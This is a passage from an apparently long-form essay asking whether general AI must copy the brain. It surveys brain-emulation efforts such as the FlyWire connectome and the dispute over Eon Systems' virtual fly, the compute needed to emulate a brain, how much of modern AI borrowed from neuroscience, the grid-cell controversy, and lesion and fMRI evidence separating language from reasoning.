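V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage, I the current arriving from other neurons, R the resistance of its membrane and τ the time over which charge leaks away. Incoming current raises the voltage, and the leak returns it towards its resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and resets. Simulating the neuron this way takes only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, can take more than a thousand, and modellers can add more detail by dividing each neuron into compartments with their own voltages. Nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs.

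The model also needs a body, real or virtual, so that its outputs change what it senses next. Zanichelli and colleagues base their standard for a "minimal brain emulation" on the features in the table below. Each feature ranges from pure simulation to full biological detail, and the last column shows where Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model of the fly's brain falls on each scale.

| Feature | Pure simulation | Full detail | Shiu's fly-brain model |
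| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connections | Random or invented | Complete, verified connectome | Connectome |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Brain and most of the body | About nine-tenths of the brain |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory or inhibitory |
| Plasticity | None | Connections change, grow and disappear | None |
| Neuron model | Simple units without spikes | Several compartments per neuron | Leaky integrate-and-fire |
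| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting chemical systems | None |
| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster | Fast enough for spikes |

No model of any animal does well in every respect. The worm is the most sobering case, because researchers have had its wiring diagram for forty years and still have no complete emulation. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces a zigzag crawl towards a chemical. The OpenWorm project, running since 2011, has reproduced basic movement but not the worm's ability to learn or to find its way by temperature. A detailed model needs electrical measurements that nobody has for most of the worm's neurons.

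Another approach trains an artificial network to predict a worm's next brain activity from its recent brain activity, without modelling the biology. With recordings from 284 worms, Simeon and colleagues got useful predictions about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. To reach 180 steps, or about two minutes, they would need recordings from around 8,400 worms.

Zebrafish may soon offer a better test. Researchers have recorded the activity of over 70,000 neurons in one larva and are mapping the same fish's connectome, which would let them check directly how well its wiring explains its activity. Very few datasets include both a connectome and activity recordings from the same animal.

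### The fly that was not uploaded

Work on the fruit fly has got furthest. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. Shiu and colleagues built their model almost directly from this connectome. They gave every neuron the same simple equation, used the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection, and predicted from images of the brain whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets. The only number they had to tune was the effect of a single synapse, which they set so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a motor neuron for feeding at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

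They then predicted what would happen when experimenters switched particular neurons on or off in real flies, and 91 per cent of 164 predictions were correct. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about function. However, the tests concentrated on the feeding and grooming circuits, which researchers already understood well. The model also lacks the constant activity of a living brain, because its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them.

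The FlyWire map leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns commands from the brain into leg movements. Two connectomes published in 2026 include it. One, in *Nature*, covers a fly's brain and nerve cord together, and the other, in *Cell*, covers a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,691 neurons.

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly driven by Shiu's earlier brain model. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, called it "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the fly worked, and it was far more careful than the publicity.

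The connectome supplied the wiring of the main brain model. It also shaped a second model, of the fly's visual system, which other researchers had trained to detect motion. Eon Systems concedes that this second model's activity is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The body, which has 87 joints, and the software that moves its legs both came from NeuroMechFly, an existing model based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. The software had learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's engineers set the links between brain and body partly by hand. Every 15 milliseconds, their program reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Some of these steer the fly left or right, and others make it go forward or groom. A motor neuron for the mouthparts triggers feeding. The company compares this to predicting a car's movements from its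 steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine.

So the brain model chooses among a few ready-made behaviours, and the borrowed body carries them out. Preserving Hope argues that Eon could have replaced the connectome with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and produced much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, makes a similar objection in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. A body that can already balance and walk can turn even random signals into steps and hide a brain model's errors.

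Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. It did, although worms have no legs, which shows that fly-like walking is no evidence of a fly-like brain. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network might do as well, and that Eon has not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model is more accurate than a random one. Brunton's hybrid is not an exact test of Eon's fly, because her team trained a network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, while Eon says that it chose its translation by hand.

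Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains for future uploading, called the video misleading. He thinks an upload's neurons would have to behave like those of a real fly doing the same thing, and biologists still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves. Others objected that "upload" implies transferring a particular animal, with its memories and its responses to new situations. Eon's fly can't learn, and it responds to sugar the same way whether or not it has just eaten.

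Andregg answered that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope replies that by this standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as was any other model that uses real wiring. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". The critics are right to object to the word "upload". The 2024 predictions are much better evidence for emulation than the 2026 video, because they concerned particular neurons and involved no capable body that could hide the model's mistakes.

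### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but the effect of a connection depends on how much transmitter one neuron releases and how the other responds. Shiu's model gives every synapse the same strength, which cannot be quite right. Synapse size may allow better estimates, since it reliably predicts strength in mouse cortex. Recordings of neural activity also help, but many different combinations of strengths can produce the same activity, so a model can match the recordings even if its strengths are wrong.

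Neurons also communicate outside the wiring, through chemical signals called neuromodulators, for example when an animal is hungry or afraid. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from predictions based on the connectome, partly because neurons release some chemicals away from synapses. The mouse brain contains between 500 and 850 known peptides, many of them signalling molecules, and researchers have sensors for only a few.

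The most serious omission for intelligence is plasticity. A widely used rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed:

Δw = A₊·e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋·e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

Here Δw is the change in strength, Δt is the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's, A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ, a few tens of milliseconds, sets how quickly the effect fades as the spikes get further apart. The rule is too simple, because real synapses also respond to how fast neurons fire and to bursts of spikes. To find better rules, experimenters have to follow molecular changes in living tissue for hours or days, because a photograph of a dead brain shows only the results of learning and not the rule that produced them.

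An emulation without such rules might still recognise a face or answer a question about its childhood, but it could not form new long-term memories, so it could never learn a colleague's name or a new job. Human-level general intelligence includes the ability to learn, so an emulation with a perfect wiring diagram but fixed connections would not have it.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose to work around these gaps by studying small animals in which researchers can measure everything. If the shape and molecules of a worm's or fish's synapse turn out to predict how the synapse behaves, the same method might work on images of a mammal's brain. The plan is sensible, but nobody has shown that it works for a whole animal.

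### Scaling up to 86 billion neurons

The images alone would take up about 2.4 zettabytes before compression. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, so if each pixel of the three-dimensional image is a cube 10 nanometres across, the image contains 1.2 × 10²¹ pixels, each taking two bytes. One estimate put the world's total digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. Engineers have already compressed images of this kind 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would bring the total down to about 19 exabytes. The largest technology companies could probably store that much.

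Imaging the brain is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 electron microscopes would need ten years to image one human brain, or 300,000 microscope-years. Their figures for the mouse suggest this may be too low. They say that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the advanced microscopes now in use at the Allen Institute, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. A human brain is roughly 2,600 times larger, so the same machines would need between 500,000 and 650,000 microscope-years. At the zebrafish price of $100 a neuron, reconstructing 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, which may be cheaper to trace, and automation should cut the price further, but a hundredfold reduction would still leave a cost of $86 billion.

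Running the model looks easier. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Suppose that the computer stores a single four-byte number for each synapse, and that each chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, like NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra:

100 trillion synapses × 4 bytes = 400 terabytes

400 terabytes ÷ 288 gigabytes per chip ≈ 1,400 chips

With 1,000 trillion synapses, the model needs 4 petabytes of memory and about 14,000 chips. Synapses that change with use need several numbers each, which multiplies the memory needed again. Companies already build larger machines than these to train AI.

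Lu and colleagues have run a model of this size, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. By the same arithmetic, they would have needed about 12,000 of their 16-gigabyte chips, and they used 14,012. The model took between one and two minutes to simulate a second of brain activity. It is human only in scale, because they estimated its connections from brain scans made up of cubes three millimetres across, and scans of that kind cannot show individual synapses.

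The number of operations per second depends on how much detail turns out to matter. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, which is so wide that it mostly records our ignorance. For a simple model, one can get a rough figure by supposing that the computer updates each of 100 trillion synapses every tenth of a millisecond, with one operation per update:

10¹⁴ synapses × 10⁴ updates per second = 10¹⁸ operations per second

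El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than five petabytes of fast memory, can do about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations a second. A program that updated a synapse only when a spike arrived would need far fewer operations, because human neurons at rest typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a machine whose rated speed is high enough can still run slowly. None of these figures includes the computation needed to fit the model to recordings, for which Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable estimate.

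### The cost of matching a brain without copying it

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain, whatever method it used. The evidence included the number of synapses, how often signals cross them, and the efficiency of artificial networks that do the work of small parts of the brain. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

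One NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used to train AI, can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. Carlsmith's central figure is about a thousandth of the computing power that the simple emulation above would need, and a more detailed emulation would need far more. A machine that only has to match the brain's performance can ignore whatever the brain does to keep its cells alive, and can use shortcuts that evolution never found. Because researchers don't know which of the brain's processes matter, an emulation has to reproduce useless ones too.

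Carlsmith's estimate assumes that somebody has the right software, which may be very hard to create. It also leaves out the computation needed for training, which for a large AI system is far greater than the computation needed to answer one question. Emulation was meant to avoid the software problem by copying a program that already works, but this helps much less if nobody can read synaptic strengths and learning rules from a dead brain.

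### When might it happen?

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of this century if modelling neurons' electrical behaviour is enough, with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. On that schedule, a mouse emulation should be running by about 2040. Computing has kept pace, but biology has not. There is still no complete mouse connectome, and Hayworth thinks one is probably a decade or more away. He expects a true upload of a fly to take years to decades, and one of a human to take many decades or perhaps centuries.

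At the other extreme, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, said in March 2026 that people would be moving their minds to the cloud within 5 to 10 years, according to TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). The company was raising money at the time to work on mice and eventually humans. Taken literally, the forecast means that somebody will image, trace and run a human brain between 2031 and 2036. A project that started immediately would need at least 30,000 of today's microscopes to finish the imaging by 2036, and it would still have to work out what the neurons do.

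The best argument for a short timeline is that AI could speed up the work. It has already transformed how researchers trace neurons, and it could help them design microscopes and find the rules that link a synapse's shape to its strength. Experiments on living neurons will be harder to speed up, because some changes in synapses take days and researchers have to wait for them. A forecast that relies on very capable AI also gives little support to emulation as a way of creating such AI. Wissner-Gross himself presents Eon as a bet on what comes after the transition to advanced AI, so even if the most optimistic of these forecasts is right, engineers will probably build human-level machines by some other method first.

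## How much of modern AI was copied from the brain?

Engineers did not build today's leading AI systems from a connectome, so these systems do what they do without being copies of a brain. They might still depend on principles taken from the brain, as the design claim requires. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, analysed how the two fields cite each other. He found that AI researchers mostly take classical concepts from neuroscience, and he concludes that recent AI owes the field "surprisingly little" in its machinery. That seems right overall, but some parts of the machinery owe much more to neuroscience than others.

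### Ideas from brains and animals

The artificial neuron is the clearest example of something AI copied from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch that turns on when enough of its inputs are on, and showed that networks of such switches could carry out logic. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another. The units in a language model descend from these ideas, although they output continuous numbers instead of spikes. *The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) lists many other features of the brain that engineers left out, such as the computation inside a neuron's branches and the brain's many chemical signals.

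Convolutional networks, which made modern image recognition possible, also drew on studies of the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They found simple cells, which responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and complex cells, which responded to such an edge anywhere in a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modelled on these two types of cell. A modern convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, and many then keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. This lets the network recognise an object that has moved slightly.

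König and Negrello attribute the sudden improvement in image recognition in 2012 to larger networks, huge collections of labelled photographs and efficient training on modern chips, not to more realistic biology. Image recognition did borrow from the brain, but that does not explain the timing, because Hubel and Wiesel's work was already half a century old.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, came mainly from the study of animal behaviour. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns from a reward only to the extent that the reward is surprising. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this idea into learning algorithms in the 1980s. In the best-known version, the program keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward it can expect from a situation s, and after each step it calculates an error:

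δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

r is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected and the program raises V(s). In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys behaves much like δ. The neurons fire when juice arrives unexpectedly, stop responding to juice that a signal has reliably predicted, and go quiet if the predicted juice fails to arrive.

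In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) credit both animal behaviour and neural activity with inspiring reinforcement learning. Behaviour deserves most of the credit for this formula, because Sutton published it nine years before the dopamine comparison.

### Ideas found on both sides

Some AI techniques resemble processes in the brain without clearly having come from them. In *experience replay*, a program stores its past experiences and trains on random samples of them, so that it doesn't learn only from the last few moments, which are nearly identical. DeepMind used the method in its 2015 system for playing Atari games and called it biologically inspired, because the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, replays recent patterns of activity during sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had proposed experience replay in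 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. The method therefore probably didn't come from biology, though biology may have encouraged DeepMind to use it.

Whether attention was copied from the brain is harder to judge. Zador and colleagues say that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" attention in neural networks. König and Negrello acknowledge that neuroscientists had long described neurons whose response to one input depends on another, but they add that the particular scheme in today's language models had not been a major focus of neuroscience. Attention also had an obvious engineering purpose. Early translation networks had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and attention let them go back to the individual words.

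### Ideas from engineering

*Backpropagation* is the method that calculates how to adjust each weight during training. It starts from the error E at the network's output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The training program then adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces the error:

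Δw = −η ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who popularised backpropagation in 1986, were interested in minds, but they did not derive the method from observations of the brain. In its standard form, error signals travel backwards through the same weights that carried the forward signals. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that real neurons do not seem to work that way. Researchers have since looked for ways the brain might approximate backpropagation, but engineers used it without waiting for the results.

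The *transformer*, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind most large language models. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query q, a key k and a value v. It then updates word i as follows:

aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

new contentᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

The first line measures how well the query of word i matches the key of each word j. The number d is the length of the lists, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The second line mixes the words' values in those proportions. In "Maria moved the vase because she", for example, the query for "she" might match the key for "Maria", so the network would carry information about Maria into its representation of "she". During training the network can process all the words in a passage at once, which suits modern chips well. König and Negrello argue that much of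 the leap in performance came from this change of architecture, and that the transformer is not simply a more brain-like version of earlier networks.

Training on the next word also has an engineering history. In 1951, Claude Shannon used people's guesses about the next letter to measure how predictable English is, and engineers later used word prediction in speech recognition. *Brain-AI convergence* proposes that the neocortex and cerebellum also learn by predicting what comes next, and that the neocortex resembles a hierarchy of transformers. König and Negrello offer a more detailed hypothesis for experimenters to test, in which a small column of cortex does the job of one transformer block. If this hypothesis is right, engineers found one of the brain's methods without copying the brain.

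In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model attempts a mathematics problem or a program many times, and software rewards the attempts that reach the correct answer or pass the tests. Learning from reward goes back to animal psychology, but the automatic checker and the enormous number of attempts come from engineering. In one common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model in 2025, the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, instead of learning a prediction V(s). This version keeps the old idea of learning from better-than-expected results but drops the part that most resembles dopamine.

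### The case for going back to the brain

Zador and colleagues accept that AI has drifted away from neuroscience and call this a missed opportunity. The 27 authors, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, want researchers to build artificial animals and give them an *embodied Turing test*. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. In the embodied version, a robotic or simulated beaver passes if its behaviour, including its dam-building, is indistinguishable from a real beaver's.

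They start with animals because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement, while abstract thought is very recent. They infer that matching animals is most of the work of building general AI, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. They want to borrow the brain's layered control systems, in which lower levels can act partly on their own and slow, deliberate movements gradually become fast reflexes. They also want networks that start with useful built-in structure, as animals do, and that use recurrent connections and sparse spikes to save energy.

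Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, give a longer list, based on a workshop in August 2025. It includes:

- chemical-like signals that tell a system when to learn, combined with some connections that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new learning does not erase old knowledge
- a module like the cerebellum that predicts and corrects disturbances, and one like the hippocampus that stores new associations quickly
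- much more feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones
- a compact set of growth rules, like a genome, that would give a network useful starting weights in place of random ones

These are sensible research proposals, and Fellous and colleagues warn against copying brain structures without a specific idea of what they do. But they also hypothesise that general intelligence *requires* a body, partly because the only agreed examples of it have bodies. This has the same gap as the earlier argument from the only working example, because those examples don't show that a body is necessary.

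The history since 2022 also counts against the proposed order of work. Language models have become very good at mathematics and programming, although no one has yet built a convincing artificial beaver. A defender could argue that the models inherited sensorimotor knowledge second-hand, from text by people who had bodies. If so, a machine can acquire such knowledge without going through the animal stage itself.

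Zador and colleagues have a better reply to the comparison with aeroplanes. They argue that engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would do well to study birds. This is good advice about where to look for ideas, especially in robotics, but it does not show that studying birds is the only way to build such a machine.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

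Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument on the other side in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but progress eventually stalled. General methods that could use more and more computation, mainly search and learning, then overtook the hand-built systems. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

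The success of large language models fits this argument well. Sutton opposes building in what we think we know about thinking, but this does not rule out borrowing a general learning method from nature. His own reinforcement learning came from animal psychology and works better with more computation. Scale also needs a suitable architecture, as the transformer showed. Still, the essay gives reason to doubt that each feature of the brain will be useful in a machine just because it evolved.

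James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist at MIT, had made the opposite forecast a year earlier. His article *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain* (MIT School of Science, first published in *Wired* in February 2018) described a race between reverse engineering and "forward engineering that ignores the brain". It also listed things that no AI system could then do, such as using language to communicate and writing poetry. Language models can now do both, mostly as a result of forward engineering.

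The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) presents David Sussillo's account of how neuroscience and AI grew apart after a shared beginning. Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who signed the NeuroAI paper, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding an appointment at Stanford. The article suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long term.

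### Networks that come to resemble brains

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects also predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's higher visual cortex, though nobody had trained the networks on those neurons. Among the networks they compared, the ones that recognised objects better also tended to predict the neurons' activity better. Other researchers later found that the internal activity of language models predicts brain activity in people who are reading or listening.

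To score such a match, researchers show the same images to an animal and to a network. They record a neuron's response to each image s, and collect the activity of many of the network's units in a list f(s). On some of the images, they find the weights w and the constant b that best predict the neuron from the units:

predicted response = w · f(s) + b

They then test the prediction on new images. A neuron's response varies even when an animal sees the same picture twice, so researchers usually divide the network's raw score by the best score that this noise allows. If the prediction explains 30 per cent of the variation in a neuron's responses, and 60 per cent is the most any model could explain, the network scores 50 per cent.

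A high score means that a simple formula can predict the neuron's activity from the network's units, not that the network computes anything in the same way as the brain. The formula can choose among thousands of units, and even untrained networks often score better than chance. In language, part of a model's score may come from something as simple as sentence length. Scientists still disagree about how much these comparisons reveal, and *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?* cites studies that support deep networks as models of the brain as well as studies that question them.

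Even if the resemblance is real, it does not show that engineers needed to copy the brain, because the networks acquired it during training. Octopuses and people evolved eyes with lenses independently because they faced similar problems with light. If training on a task leads a network to a brain-like solution, engineers can get that solution by training on the task. Vision is a slightly less clear case than language, because convolutional networks had some of the visual cortex's structure before training.

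Convergence gives some support to a weaker form of the design claim, that every successful system must end up sharing certain principles with the brain. To test that, we would need to know whether a network can do the same job without those principles.

### The dispute over grid cells

Navigation provides an unusually good test. Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of the points in a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. They help the animal keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, which is called *path integration*. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported that grid-like units appear in networks trained to track their location, and DeepMind published a similar finding the same year. The task itself seemed to lead brains and machines to the same answer. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*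 (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) even reported grid-like activity in networks with non-spatial tasks.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They found that networks trained on path integration almost always learn the task but almost never develop grid-like units, unless researchers choose the training target carefully. The networks in the 2018 paper were trained to report their coordinates, but those in several later experiments were trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Some researchers gave these simulated cells an unusual activity pattern, with a peak surrounded by a ring where activity dropped below its normal level.

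Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that this shape makes patterns with one particular spacing especially useful to the network. If the network's units also cannot have negative activity, the best such pattern is a hexagonal grid. Real place cells look more like simple bumps, which do not favour any spacing in this way. Ila Fiete said in the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) that if researchers relax the special requirements, the networks usually don't produce grid cells, "even though they still solve the path integration task".

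Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had defended the earlier results, published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). Dorrell and Whittington do not think the need for careful settings is fatal, since the brain could use those settings. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. They think researchers now largely agree that grids arise because the code must support path integration, represent position precisely, and respect biological limits, such as firing rates that are low and never negative.

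The most important result for the design claim has survived this dispute. Many networks learned to track their position without grid cells, so this ability, at least, did not require the brain's method. But these were small simulations of a single ability, and the brain's solution may be better in large spaces or with limited energy.

Several teams are now training much larger models directly on brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink are among those that released or started building such "foundation models" of human or mouse brains this year. The models can work across individuals because different brains share collective patterns of activity, which researchers can recover from different sets of neurons, according to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*. In November 2026 Bing Wen Brunton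 and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it, and whether an explanation needs a model of the body. The answer matters to AI designers because even a model that predicted every recording perfectly would give them no principle to borrow if they didn't understand how it worked.

### Do more brain-like models work better?

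A fair test would compare what two models can do when they have the same data and computing budget but one is more brain-like. Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues did something close to this in 2020. They put a fixed model of the first stage of the visual cortex at the front of a standard image-recognition network and trained the rest as usual. The hybrid was better than the standard network at recognizing distorted images and images altered to fool it, but slightly worse at recognizing ordinary photographs.

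Researchers can also adjust a trained model to match brain recordings. Toneva (2026) calls this brain-tuning in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva tried it on speech models, using brain scans of people listening to stories, and reported improvements on tasks that depend on meaning. These gains are modest and limited to particular skills, and they don't show that a model needs brain data to become general.

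More capable models are not reliably more brain-like either. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared many image-recognition networks and found that more accurate networks generally matched the brain more closely, but that this relationship weakened among the most accurate ones.

Spiking neurons and chemical-like signals are still not standard parts of the best systems, according to König and Negrello. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because today's AI chips are excellent at multiplying large, full tables of numbers but inefficient at the sparse, irregular activity of a brain. Brain-like designs have therefore had to run on hardware better suited to other methods. Fellous and colleagues also complain that AI companies prefer to invest in methods they already have, but they list a shortage of visible success stories among the field's weaknesses. More suitable chips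 might change that, though leading AI systems reached their present abilities without such chips.

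## How does the brain divide up language, mathematics, vision, space and movement?

According to the breadth claim, a general machine needs the brain's range of abilities, connected the way the brain connects them. To test this, we have to know which abilities the brain handles separately, and we can't rely on everyday words to identify them. Mathematics, for example, could have its own area of cortex (the brain's outer layer), be a specialised use of language, or combine vision, memory and effort, and people can't tell which by observing their own thinking.

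### What scans and injuries can prove

Much of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the brain's blood. Active neurons trigger an increase in blood flow, so researchers can see which regions are more active during one task than during a similar one. To find a person's language areas, for example, they compare brain activity when the person reads sentences and when the person reads strings of made-up words. A scan can show that a region takes part in a task, but not that the task depends on it. A region that shows no activity may still be involved, because fMRI can miss activity that is weak or brief.

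Brain injuries are better evidence about what a task needs. If someone loses a region and can still do the task, the task does not need that region, at least in that person. When one ability is lost or absent while another is intact, researchers call it a *dissociation*. A dissociation might only mean that the lost ability was the more demanding one, so researchers also look for patients with the opposite pattern. The evidence is weaker when two abilities disappear together, because a stroke kills whatever tissue one artery supplied, and that may include two neighbouring systems with different functions.

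Injured brains may also reorganise, so a patient who can still calculate may be using different tissue from everyone else. Rosemary Varley, who studies language loss at University College London, and her co-workers considered this possibility in *Differentiating core and co-opted mechanisms in calculation* (2013). Scans of healthy people help to rule it out, so the two methods make up for each other's weaknesses.

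### Language and reasoning

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes the *language network* as a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The network responds to speech, writing and sign language, and is active when people produce or understand sentences. It responds most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to made-up words. Fedorenko and colleagues infer that it retrieves the meanings of words and combines them into larger structures. Textbooks often assign speaking to Broca's area and understanding to Wernicke's area, both in the left hemisphere. The paper gives these smaller areas narrower jobs, with Broca's area planning the movements of speech and Wernicke's area recognising its sounds.

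If people reason in language, the brain's language network should be more active when the reasoning gets harder, and people who have lost most of that network should reason badly. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*.

They scanned 29 healthy adults, at least 17 of them on each of three tasks. In the first task, participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. Other rules added 2 to every number or removed repeats. In the second, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. In an easy problem, the premises might be that if the block is large then it is not yellow, and that the block is large. In a harder one, the second premise was that the block *is* yellow, so participants had to reason backwards to the conclusion that it is not large. Half the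 problems used nonsense words such as "tep" and "ag", so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about blocks. In the third task, participants looked for the odd one out among geometric patterns.

The language network hardly responded to the extra reasoning. Only the number task produced a reliable increase, and the network's response to sentences was more than four times as strong. The network was active during the logic problems because participants had to read them, but it was no more active for hard problems than for easier ones. Finding number rules and solving patterns engaged the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many demanding tasks. Deduction engaged other frontal and parietal regions instead, so reasoning seems to rely on at least two sets of brain regions.

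Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A. and G.S., with severe *aphasia*, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both had lost large parts of the left frontal and temporal lobes and could not reliably tell who did what in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. worked out 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. worked out 39 of 40 and drew diagrams of the rules he found. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people, although comparing one man with a group can easily miss a moderate weakness. On a standard test of pattern reasoning, the men scored 25 and 26 out of 30, which is 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above average for their ages. Those scores are hard to explain if pattern reasoning needs grammar.

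The patients never took the logic problems, which they could not have read. The case for deduction without language therefore rests mostly on scans, plus whatever deduction the patterns require. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) adds some causal evidence. The researchers used magnetic pulses to briefly suppress part of Broca's area in 15 healthy people. The participants then got worse at judging whether two sentences, such as "Y gave X to Z" and a passive version, described the same event, but not at judging whether two "if… then" statements were logically equivalent. Suppressing a region in the middle of the frontal lobe seemed to do the reverse, but that effect was not statistically significant. In *Seeing inferences*, people who drew a simple deduction from a silent scene with no words used a network much like the one for verbal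 deduction. None of these studies is decisive, but they agree despite having different weaknesses.

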